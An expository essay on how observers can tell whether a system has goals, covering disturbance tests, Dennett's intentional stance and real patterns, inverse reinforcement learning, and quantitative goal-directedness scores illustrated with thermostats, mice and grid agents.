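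Persistence and plasticity alone are therefore weak grounds for ascribing a goal. An observer can either add Nagel's requirement or accept that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that a marble has very little of it. The second option is usually more practical, provided the observer reports the range of pushes and starting points the system could handle, because a list of the pushes it returned from is much more informative than a general statement that it returns when pushed.

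### Guidance from a larger field

Babcock and McShea count a rock falling down a well as goal-directed, though only minimally. Their field theory explains why systems show persistence and plasticity: a small entity moves inside a larger structure, the field, which directs it. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, applies this to thermostats, torpedoes, organisms seeking food and even evolution. The field is gravity for the rock, and for a homing torpedo it is the sound spreading from the target ship.

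The dung beetle is Babcock and McShea's best case, because experimenters have tested what guides it. It steers by polarized light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer navigate away from the dung pile. Babcock and McShea argue that nothing inside the beetle could guide it alone, since its nerves hold no fresh information about where the pile is. A fixed sequence of steps would fail as soon as something knocked the beetle off course, but the beetle can use the light wherever it ends up.

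This theory makes grain part of the definition of goal-directedness. To apply it, an observer must first specify the small entity and the larger field. At the scale of the ground around the pile, the sky directs the beetle. Inside the beetle's head, one brain region directs smaller parts nested within it. If the observer counts the beetle, the pile and the sky as a single system, the description includes nothing larger to direct it. Two observers who divide the scene differently can therefore agree about every movement of the beetle and still disagree about what is goal-directed.

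Babcock and McShea also describe a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea. On their view, the swimmer's movement away from the shore is goal-directed, even if the swimmer is struggling to get back. They add that it does not show agency, which requires the directing fields to be mainly inside the agent, as they are when someone swims out to escape noisy children. Still, it is strange to call the swimmer's movement goal-directed, and it may not even meet their own criteria. Rip currents are typically narrow, and if a swimmer drifts out of one sideways, the current does not bring the swimmer back to the same course.

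A more practical limitation is that a field does not direct everything in it. A torpedo with a broken microphone travels through the same sound as a working one but does not steer by it. Babcock and McShea accept this and say their theory does not predict whether a given entity will be goal-directed, since that depends on its internal mechanisms. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) criticizes field theory for treating all systems, including living ones, as by-products of their relations to fields. Whether or not that criticism holds, the theory suggests a useful addition to the disturbance test, which is to identify what carries the information about the target, block it, and see whether the correction stops.

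### Describing a goal-directed process before explaining it

Field theory, negative feedback and genetic programs are all explanations of goal-directed behavior. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, warn against building any such explanation into the description of the behavior. Birds may build nests by following simple rules or by remembering and learning. A philosopher who decides in advance that only one of these is goal-directed has settled an empirical question by definition. For the same reason, they object to using "goal-directed" and "having a goal" interchangeably, since the second phrase suggests that a goal inside the organism causes the behavior.

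Hill and colleagues use blood clotting as their main example. It serves to prevent dangerous blood loss, but nobody would explain it by beliefs or desires. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injuries and instead respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, meaning something that indicates a condition requiring action. Markers can be misleading, since the same sequence can appear on a fatty plaque in an uninjured artery, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

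A marker can also work on a much shorter timescale than the goal. The goal of eating is to nourish the body's tissues, but food can take hours to reach them, and an animal that kept eating until then would eat far too much. Stomach stretch is one of the signals that end the meal sooner. An observer who used tissue nourishment as the outcome variable, and recorded it only during the meal, would see the animal stop eating before that variable had changed much. An observer who recorded stomach stretch instead would see a quick correction, but might conclude that the animal eats to fill its stomach.

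Hill and colleagues consider a clot in an uninjured artery a mistake, and they treat the possibility of mistakes as central to goal-directedness. An action has to happen when, and only when, it is needed. This requirement goes beyond persistence and plasticity, because a disturbance test shows only whether a variable returned. To call a failure a mistake, the observer must already have a view about what was supposed to happen. For living things, Hill and colleagues can appeal to survival, but a missile that chases a flare has made a mistake only by the standards of the people who built or fired it.

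According to Nahas, the philosopher Hans Jonas raised a related problem about the 1943 paper. Rosenblueth and colleagues had noticed that a machine with poorly damped feedback overshoots its target, overcorrects, and swings further off each time. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. Jonas argued that the patient has failed, because the patient was trying to drink, and that the feedback account cannot make sense of this failure. The example also shows that the disturbance test can miss a goal, since the patient wants the water even though the hand does not settle on its target. Failing the test is stronger evidence against a goal when the observer has reason to think the system could have made the correction.

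Some goal-directed processes may not involve this kind of correction. Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that clotting stops because of feedback about whether the clot has worked. If they are right, disturbing blood flow after a clot has formed might produce no response, even though the process as a whole reliably prevents blood loss.

### What the observer chooses, and what happens anyway

A result from the disturbance test is incomplete unless the observer specifies which variable returned, after which pushes, from which starting points, to within what margin, and by when. The observer chooses all of these, so two observers can report different results without contradicting each other. The marble always comes back after a gentle push, but not after a push over the rim. If someone builds a small dam, the river may no longer reach the sea a week later, but it will reach the sea again once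 the water spills over.

A poor choice of timescale can still produce a wrong answer, because the observer may miss evidence. An observer who says after one week that "the river has stopped for good" is making a prediction that will prove false when water comes over the dam.

Once two observers have agreed on the variable, the pushes, the margin and the waiting time, whether the variable returns doesn't depend on their judgment. If one reports that the room's temperature returned to within half a degree of 20 within an hour, and the other reports that it did not, at least one has misread the thermometer or run a different test. They can still reasonably disagree about whether such a return, over that range of pushes, is enough to call the system goal-directed.

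## Testing whether beliefs and desires predict a system better than mechanism does

Observers who agree on the result of a disturbance test but disagree on whether it shows a goal can turn to the intentional stance. They ascribe beliefs and desires to the system, predict its behavior from them, and check whether these predictions are better than those they could have made by other means.

### Three ways to make a prediction

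Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does roughly this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. We expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This is quicker, but it fails when the thing stops working as designed. To predict what the clock will do when it is full of liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance.

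To use the intentional stance, an observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of those beliefs. As a first approximation, Dennett assumes that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. For people, the default desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate where the system falls short.

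Predictions from beliefs and desires are usually coarse. A typical chess position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win can ignore the rest, even without knowing which of the good moves the player will choose. Similarly, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases this way, but an observer may be quite sure that a particular trader won't buy utilities today.

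The strategy needs a safeguard, because an observer can apply it to anything. Dennett imagines describing the lectern in his lecture room as an agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody already knew that, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to fit. Ascribing a goal has to help the observer predict something they couldn't have predicted otherwise. Lightning is a harder case. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. This description was useful for protecting a water pump, though it would be odd to conclude that lightning really wants anything.

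### The Martian and the stock order

If the test depends on what other methods of prediction the observer has, a clever enough observer might never need to mention goals. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians see Wall Street as a cloud of particles and can calculate days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. It seems they would find no beliefs or desires on Wall Street, so whether people have them would depend on how limited the observer is.

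Dennett replies with the case of the stockbroker whose every finger movement the Martians can predict. Countless other motions, even by a different person, would have placed the same order for 500 shares of General Motors and had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't realize this would be missing something about the world, even though all their predictions came true. This resembles the plasticity that a disturbance test looks for, because many different routes lead to the same outcome.

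A Martian could discover this pattern by rerunning the physics from many slightly different starting points. That would take a lot of computation, but it would confirm that the pattern exists. The amount of computation is clearer in Dennett's second example, a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the phone with someone who is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour. She tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after many calculations, including how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. To a Martian with no concept of a goal, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets with a human must already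 think that this human, at least, believes and wants things.

### Noisy pictures

The Martian story assumes that there is a real pattern in what people do. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what this could mean with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, starting with black, to make five black bars, and added different amounts of random noise to different pictures. The bars are obvious in the cleanest picture, but in the noisiest nobody could tell there had been any.

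Somebody can send a friend one of these pictures by listing all 900 dots, at one bit each, or by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so if nine dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 90 bits and the whole message is much shorter than the full list. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, identifying each one separately would take 2,250 bits, but a code that takes advantage of wrong dots being rarer than right ones needs only about 730. If half the dots are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing.

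Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For many purposes an inexact copy of the data is enough, and then "bars, with 25 percent noise" is a very short description. It must include the error rate so that whoever uses it knows how far to rely on the bars.

Sending a picture's name, such as the letter F, instead of the picture saves nothing if every possible picture of 900 dots has a name, because the names would need to be 900 bits long. Likewise, an observer who invents a new goal to explain each thing a system does saves nothing over listing what the system does.

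The format of the data also affects whether people notice a pattern. If someone converts one of the noisier pictures into a string of base-16 digits, hardly anyone would see the bars. They are still there by Dennett's criterion, so an observer who reports no pattern has missed evidence.

Looking from closer or further away does not always reveal a system's goal either. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell goes off. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. William Poundstone estimated that a self-copying machine containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10 trillion cells. At a millimeter per cell, the screen would be three kilometers across. Someone near it would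 see flickering dots, and someone far enough away to see all of it would see a haze. But an observer who guessed that the computer was playing chess, and worked out which dots stood for which moves, could predict its next move without calculating how any cell would change.

### Two good predictors with different error rates

Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a noisy picture. Jones assumes the picture shows bars and accepts many errors. Brown has noticed a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes far fewer errors. Brown may say that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, but Jones can answer that he couldn't make so much money betting on it if it were.

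On even one-dollar bets, Jones, who is right 75 percent of the time, gains an average of 50 cents per bet, and Brown, who is right 95 percent of the time, gains 90 cents. If Jones can place two bets in the time Brown takes to calculate one, Jones makes an average of a dollar while Brown makes 90 cents. They describe the data at different grains, and which grain is better depends on how much errors cost and how much time there is to calculate. Dennett takes a similar example about animals from William Wimsatt. A bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater averages over a whole area full of ants.

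In another of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown have slightly different accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Brown's account predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones's predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, for instance about what she would order for dinner. Over the long run both may predict equally well, with nothing in their mistakes that would help either improve. Dennett thinks no deeper fact would then settle which account describes her real beliefs.

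If the two men watched Ella more closely, the evidence would shift sharply toward Brown in the last few hundred milliseconds before she acts. But anyone who uses that evidence has switched from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance. Both men had agreed to ignore such details so that they could predict further ahead with reasonable effort.

In *True Believers*, Dennett calls such ties practically negligible for human beings, though important in theory. They should be more common for simple systems. Dennett imagines improving a thermostat by giving it eyes that can recognize shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer jobs the device could do other than heating a room, and so fewer rival accounts of what it wants.

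### Real, or only useful?

Dennett's early wording suggested that goals are only useful descriptions. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as writing that one can decide pragmatically whether something is an intentional system, without reference to whether it really has beliefs. *Real Patterns* defends a view he calls mild realism and compares beliefs to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but physicists need it to describe real forces. Other points are equally well defined but have no use, such as the center of the smallest sphere containing every sock Dennett has ever lost.

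Dennett places this view between several others. Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behavior also exists, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. Dennett answers that an orderly pattern can result from many small processes, none of which contains it. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will abandon the idea of beliefs. Dennett grants that a detailed enough description of the brain would predict more, but thinks it might be far too cumbersome to use. Richard Rorty holds that the pattern depends entirely on the observer. Dennett replies that followers of astrology also see elaborate patterns, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

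Fodor and Churchland agree with Dennett that ascribing beliefs and desires predicts human behavior very well. Someone who only wants to know what a system will do next can therefore ignore much of this dispute. The dispute matters more in a case like Ella's, because if Fodor is right, examining her brain could in principle show which account was true.

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up* (2024), applies Dennett's idea to everything that science studies, as he and Don Ross had done in a 2007 book. On their view, "to be is to be a real pattern", and a pattern is real if we need it for generalizations that predict and explain. What exists is therefore relative to scale. A few particles in a vast empty space exist, but they do not make up anything like an ideal gas. Time also matters, since Boyle's law, by which the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature falls as its volume grows, holds only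 approximately, and only when the volume changes slowly.

If goals are patterns of this kind, a system could have a goal at the scale of hours and none at the scale of milliseconds. The goal would still not be a matter of opinion, because an observer who specifies a scale can be wrong about what exists at that scale. Ladyman also warns that the Game of Life is misleading in some ways as a model. It has a bottom level that determines everything else, and its patterns show up in only one kind of data, whereas real objects show up in several. This suggests checking whether a goal helps predict more than one kind of behavior. If a company seems to want to enter a new market, that goal should help predict whom it hires as well as what it advertises.

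McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that there is no way to separate real patterns from spurious ones. One can split any data set into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and scientists often take several of the patterns seriously. In measurements of photosynthesis in evergreen conifers, for example, botanists have found a daily pattern, one that repeats every few days, and a seasonal one, and have traced each to a different process in the leaves. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

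The conifers are good evidence that a single record can contain real patterns on several timescales. They are weaker evidence that every pattern is real, because botanists have a separate explanation for each of these three patterns. McAllister thinks economy of description and successful prediction are not enough to identify the real patterns. But his definition also counts a random string of digits as a pattern, and nobody could use one to shorten the record or predict tomorrow's measurement.

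### A goal for every system

Dennett's account is informal, so it leaves open whether having a goal limits how a system can behave. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, answer this question for a simplified mathematical version of his account. At each step, the system receives one of a finite number of inputs and performs one of a finite number of actions. The observer knows the system's whole policy, including what it would do after any possible series of inputs, so any remaining uncertainty can't come from missing evidence about behavior.

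A goal-and-belief reading of such a system consists of an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings, so it need not resemble the real ones. The system's supposed goal is to make the event happen at least once. The reading fits if no other policy would be more likely to achieve this in the imagined environment.

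Every system has at least one reading of this kind. If we imagine an environment where success is impossible whatever the system does, all policies do equally badly, so all of them are optimal. This reading is as uninformative as a goal that assigns zero reward to everything.

A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one under the reading, so that anyone who knew the reading could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues say that such a reading specifies the policy, and they prove that a reading can specify a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

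McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. It works for any deterministic policy, such as that of the broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. The policy is paired with an imagined environment that supplies a random input at each step and grants success with probability 3/4 for as long as the system does exactly what the policy prescribes. If the system ever does anything else, success becomes permanently impossible.

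A system that follows the policy has a (1/4)ⁿ chance of not having succeeded after n steps. This chance shrinks toward zero, so the system is certain to succeed eventually. A system that follows the policy for nine steps and always departs from it on the tenth has only ten chances to succeed. It fails with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, which is enough to make the second policy worse. The probability of success at each step could be different, but it can't be 1, because a system certain to have succeeded already could do anything afterward. The inputs are random so that every situation has some chance of coming up. Otherwise many policies would be equally good, differing only in situations that never arise.

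Policies that involve chance fail the stricter requirement because they are never the only optimal ones. A thermostat that tosses a coin is equivalent to a random choice among thermostats that don't, so its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs. At least one of them must therefore do at least as well.

Showing that a system's behavior is optimal for some goal therefore does not prove that the system is an agent, because the behavior of the broken thermostat, or of a music box, is also optimal for some goal. McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for attempts to tell agents from devices by Bayesian comparison. Anyone making such a comparison would need some further reason to consider one goal more plausible than another.

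Grain can affect whether a policy is deterministic. Suppose a heater comes on every time its sensor detects cold, but after a random delay of up to half a second. If the record includes the exact delay, the heater's policy involves chance, and no reading can specify it. The policy is deterministic, and some reading can specify it, if the record shows only whether the heat came on.

The theorem does not show that all readings are equally good. To say that the thermostat believes it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success, an observer has to write out its entire policy. By Dennett's criterion, this saves nothing over describing the policy directly. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a belief would ever be a fruitful explanation. They say their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, a way to rank readings as better or worse, or as more natural for the behavior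 in question.

They suspect that the answer involves limits on what a system can remember or compute. The absent-minded driver, a standard problem in decision theory, shows how such limits could help. In McGregor and colleagues' version, a motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second but can't remember having passed any. A driver who always turns takes the first exit, and one who never turns drives on forever. A driver who turns with probability p at each exit takes the second with probability (1 − p)p. This is highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2, so the only optimal strategy without memory is to toss a fair coin at each exit. An observer who knows about the memory problem can recognize a goal in behavior that otherwise looks aimless.

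### Beliefs that keep up with the evidence

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can badly misjudge its beliefs, even when the system behaves optimally. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once, as in McGregor and colleagues' framework. If its first step succeeds, it ends up in situation X, where action A would bring another success. If the first step fails, it ends up in situation Y, where only action B would bring success. The system can't tell which situation it is in. Even if X is 90 percent likely, it should choose B, because in X it has already achieved its goal. An observer who thought it was only trying to succeed on the next step would conclude that it believed it was in Y.

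Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also look at what happens inside the system. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible without seeing the full state of the world. To interpret a system as solving a POMDP, the observer assigns each of its internal states a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world. When the system receives an input, its new internal state must represent the belief that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief, the system's action and the input. The system's output must always be the best action given its current belief.

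For example, suppose a thermostat stores a number that an observer interprets as its probability that the room is cold. Its sensor is right 80 percent of the time, and the room does not change between two readings. If the number starts at 0.5 and the sensor reports cold twice, Bayes' rule requires it to rise to 0.8 and then to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. A thermostat whose number stays at 0.8 after the second reading does not fit this interpretation, even if it turns on the heat at the same moment as one that follows Bayes' rule. A different interpretation might fit it, or none might.

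The beliefs must be consistent with one another but need not be correct. A thermostat next to a sunny window could follow Bayes' rule and still be wrong about the rest of the room. The observer can also choose a coarse grain, since several internal states may represent the same belief.

This standard is stricter than optimal behavior, and in one way it is too strict. It requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes any system that only approximates Bayes' rule, as people and animals presumably do at best. The observer must also know how the machine works inside and have already decided where it begins and ends. The standard is lenient in another way. If an interpretation treats an input as impossible, it places no constraint on what the machine does when that input arrives, so an observer could protect a poor interpretation by declaring impossible any inputs that would count against it.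 McGregor and colleagues note that an earlier version of this approach, which covered beliefs but not goals, set fairly weak conditions, and that a system meeting them would have more than one interpretation.

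## Scoring behavior against stated goals

If every system's behavior fits some goal, an observer needs a way to rank the candidate goals. Machine learning researchers rank them by how probable each one makes the recorded behavior.

### Working backward from behavior to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to recover the reward from the behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given behavior is optimal. The main difficulty is that a great many rewards usually fit the same behavior.

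A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior. Under it, a mouse in a maze does equally well whether it runs to the cheese or away from it.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from two others. The first is that a reward can be shifted and rescaled without affecting behavior. A mouse for which four squares are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one for which they are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an observer doesn't need to choose between the two. The second is that rewards that really are different can produce the same behavior in a particular maze. If the cheese is always under a lamp, a mouse that wants cheese takes the same path as one that wants light.

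Moving the lamp would solve that problem. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs only a few experiments to recover an optimal agent's reward, apart from its units. However, a reward of zero everywhere fits the results of every experiment. Amin and Singh don't count this against a method, because a mouse that is indifferent to everything may do anything, including what a hungry mouse would do.

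The observer also has to assume a horizon. Inverse reinforcement learning usually represents it by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward once for every step the agent waits. Suppose a mouse passes up a crumb beside it for a piece of cheese three steps away. If γ is 0.9, the cheese must be worth at least 1/0.9³, or about 1.4 crumbs. If γ is 0.5, it must be worth at least 8. An observer who assumes the wrong horizon can badly misjudge how much the mouse likes cheese, and may never discover the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that, for one standard method, if the assumed discount factor is wrong, either no reward function reproduces the behavior or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward function may not be the true one.

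More varied evidence helps here too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for a common type of problem, observers can recover a reward up to a constant if they see the behavior it produces under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes inferring the horizon along with the reward, and shows that when data are scarce, assuming a shorter horizon makes the inferred reward generalize better to new situations. The horizon that gives the best predictions may therefore be shorter than the one the system uses.

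### Agents and devices

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that there is a reward to find. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask whether a goal explains a system's behavior better than a mechanism does. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. An observer can describe any system either way, but one description is often much simpler. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. Even if a neural network that plays go only reacts to each position without looking ahead, "it wants to win at go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

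The test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device rule gives a move for each situation, defined by the triangle's last move and what is now in front of it (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons). There are 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. The device mixture averages the predictions of all these rules, including ones that sometimes misfire. This average can be computed by counting the triangle's past moves in each situation. The first time a situation comes up, each move gets a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move all n times the situation came up before, that move gets (n + 1)/(n + 4).

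The agent mixture has four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues work out the best moves from every square. They assume that the agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and then average over the goals and over all values of ε. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that the two mixtures assign to the moves the triangle made. Orseau and colleagues report each of these as a negative natural logarithm, so lower is better, and a difference of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

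| Path | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The device mixture predicts circling well because the same situations keep coming up. On the first lap they are all new, and the mixture predicts no better than chance, so an observer who stopped watching then would have no evidence that the triangle was following a rule. By the start of the seventh lap, the mixture gives the next move a probability of 70 percent. Under this rule, the total log loss for a loop through four situations is about 18.1 nats over 25 steps, close to the 18.0 that Orseau and colleagues report. Chance predictions would give 25 × ln 4, or 34.7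 nats.

The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed to reach the blue balloon, but its trip still favors the agent by odds of about 100,000 to one. The balloon is hard to reach, so the triangle is unlikely to have arrived there by accident.

For the random path, both mixtures do slightly worse than chance, which would score 138.6. Bayes' rule still gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, because the framework allows only two options. An observer should therefore compare both scores with chance before trusting the verdict.

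The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. The devices in this experiment remember only their last move. Orseau and colleagues discuss a mixture of all computable devices, weighted toward short programs. Some of those devices would contain a program that plans for a goal, so describing an agent as a device would lengthen the description by at most the fixed length of that program. To keep the distinction meaningful, they suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well. The verdict would then depend partly on how much computation the observer has available, much as it did for Dennett's Martians, so Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective.

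### How long goals last

In another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device scores 64.5. An agent that must keep one goal throughout scores 92.1, because much of the journey counts as mistakes. On that comparison, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. But an agent that can switch goals scores 30.3, which makes the odds about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

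The switching agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), which is 10 percent at step 9 and 1 percent at step 99. If the agent never switches, allowing for switches worsens the score by at most ln 101, or 4.6 nats, over 100 steps. If it switches at step 50, the switch itself worsens the score by roughly ln 51 + ln 4, or 5.3 nats. Here the option improved the score by nearly 62 nats. The triangle still has to keep each goal for a while to look like an agent. If it changed goals at every step, the option would not help, because the observer would soon need several nats to explain a move that chance explains with 1.4.

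So the verdict depends on how long the observer assumes goals last, but the evidence still favors one assumption. All three scores are for the same moves, and the switching agent predicts them best by a wide margin. An observer who considered only lasting goals missed this evidence by leaving out a hypothesis that the record strongly supports.

Orseau and colleagues took the idea of switching from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), which studied how people infer goals. Sixteen participants watched a small circle, which they took to be an alien, move through a maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings correlated at .82 with those of a model with one fixed goal and at .97 with those of a model in which the goal could change. Another sixteen participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been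 pursuing at an earlier point. For these judgments, the correlations were .57 and .95.

The switching model best fitted people's ratings when the chance of a goal change was set at 25 percent per step in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second. When people look back, they may assume that goals are shorter-lived. But the second group had also read that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, which could have had the same effect. A cruder rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved toward, did nearly as well as the switching model, with correlations of .96 and .91.

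With real animals, it is less clear how many goals to allow. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) analyzed records of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth, where they could get water at most once every 90 seconds. On paths held back for testing, a model with one goal had an average loss of 0.87 (lower is better). The loss was 0.65 with three goals, which the researchers identify as finding water, going home and exploring, and 0.52 with six. For human-controlled robot arms, the loss fell from 1.81 with two goals to 0.82 with six.

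Because these are tests on new paths, overfitting doesn't explain the improvement. But with more than four goals, the robot records broke up into segments too short to name, some just small adjustments of the gripper. Sheng and colleagues chose three goals for the mice partly because the task has two obvious events, drinking and returning home. They also penalized their model for switching too often. The number of goals that predicts best may differ from the number that people can understand, and choosing between them means choosing a grain.

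### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares goals with random choice instead of with devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the most developed form of the goal score.

A goal alone does not predict behavior, because the system might be good or bad at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average level of success that a system could have. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. The score comes from whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

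score = max E[ Σ ( ln p(d) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here d is a decision the system makes, k is the number of options it had, and p(d) is the probability that a policy gives to that decision. The sum covers all the decisions, E averages over the system's own behavior, and max selects the best-predicting policy. For a single decision, the policies have the form

p(d) = exp(βU(d)) / Σ exp(βU(d′)),

where U(d) is the expected value of option d and the sum covers all the options. The number β represents how rational the system is. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best option.

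Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time, the best-predicting policy does too, which requires β = (ln 9)/2, or about 1.1. The score is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2, or about 0.37 nats.

| How often the mouse chooses the cheese | Goal score (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
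| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Scores for separate decisions add up. A mouse that chooses the cheese 60 percent of the time scores about 2 nats over 100 choices, more than a mouse that always chooses the cheese scores on one choice. A goal score therefore means little unless the observer also reports how many decisions it covers and how many options each one offered.

When decisions affect later ones, MacDermott and colleagues find β with an algorithm:

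1. Start with a guess for β.
2. Work backward from the last step to find the value of each action, assuming that the agent will be equally imperfect later on.
3. Turn these values into a policy, using the exponential formula.
4. Compare the average success of this policy with that of the real system. Raise β if the system does better and lower it if the system does worse.
5. Repeat until the two match.

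If the observer doesn't know the goal, the algorithm also adjusts the candidate goal, for instance by representing it with a neural network. This search can get stuck before it finds the best goal, so the result is only a lower bound.

The score does not depend on the units of the goal, because doubling every value halves β. It is zero for a system that chooses at random. It reaches its maximum, the sum of ln k over all decisions, when each decision has a single best choice and the system always makes it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 percent of the time also scores 0.37, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can add a minus sign to the score of a system that does worse than chance.

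According to one theorem about time horizons, a system whose decisions can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state of affairs must score at least as high for goals about the earlier state as for goals about the later outcome. For example, if a student's revision tonight can affect next week's exam only through what she knows tomorrow, an observer can find evidence of a goal tomorrow. But the observer has to measure everything through which the revision could affect the exam, and can't tell from the score that the exam was her ultimate goal.

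### What the experiments measured

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. An optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 nats. When they enlarged the goal to four squares, the optimal policy's score fell to 18.9, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. When the algorithm had to infer the goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy for four goal squares kept heading for the nearest ones, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the goal it was optimal for.

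Policies that sometimes act at random scored much lower. With a random move 10 percent of the time, the score for the intended goal was 2.4, although the algorithm found another goal that scored 26.1. This is probably because the exponential formula assumes that harmful mistakes are rarer than harmless ones, while an agent that errs at random is as likely to step toward the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume random errors of this kind, so the two methods could give different answers about how well a goal explains the same error-prone behavior.

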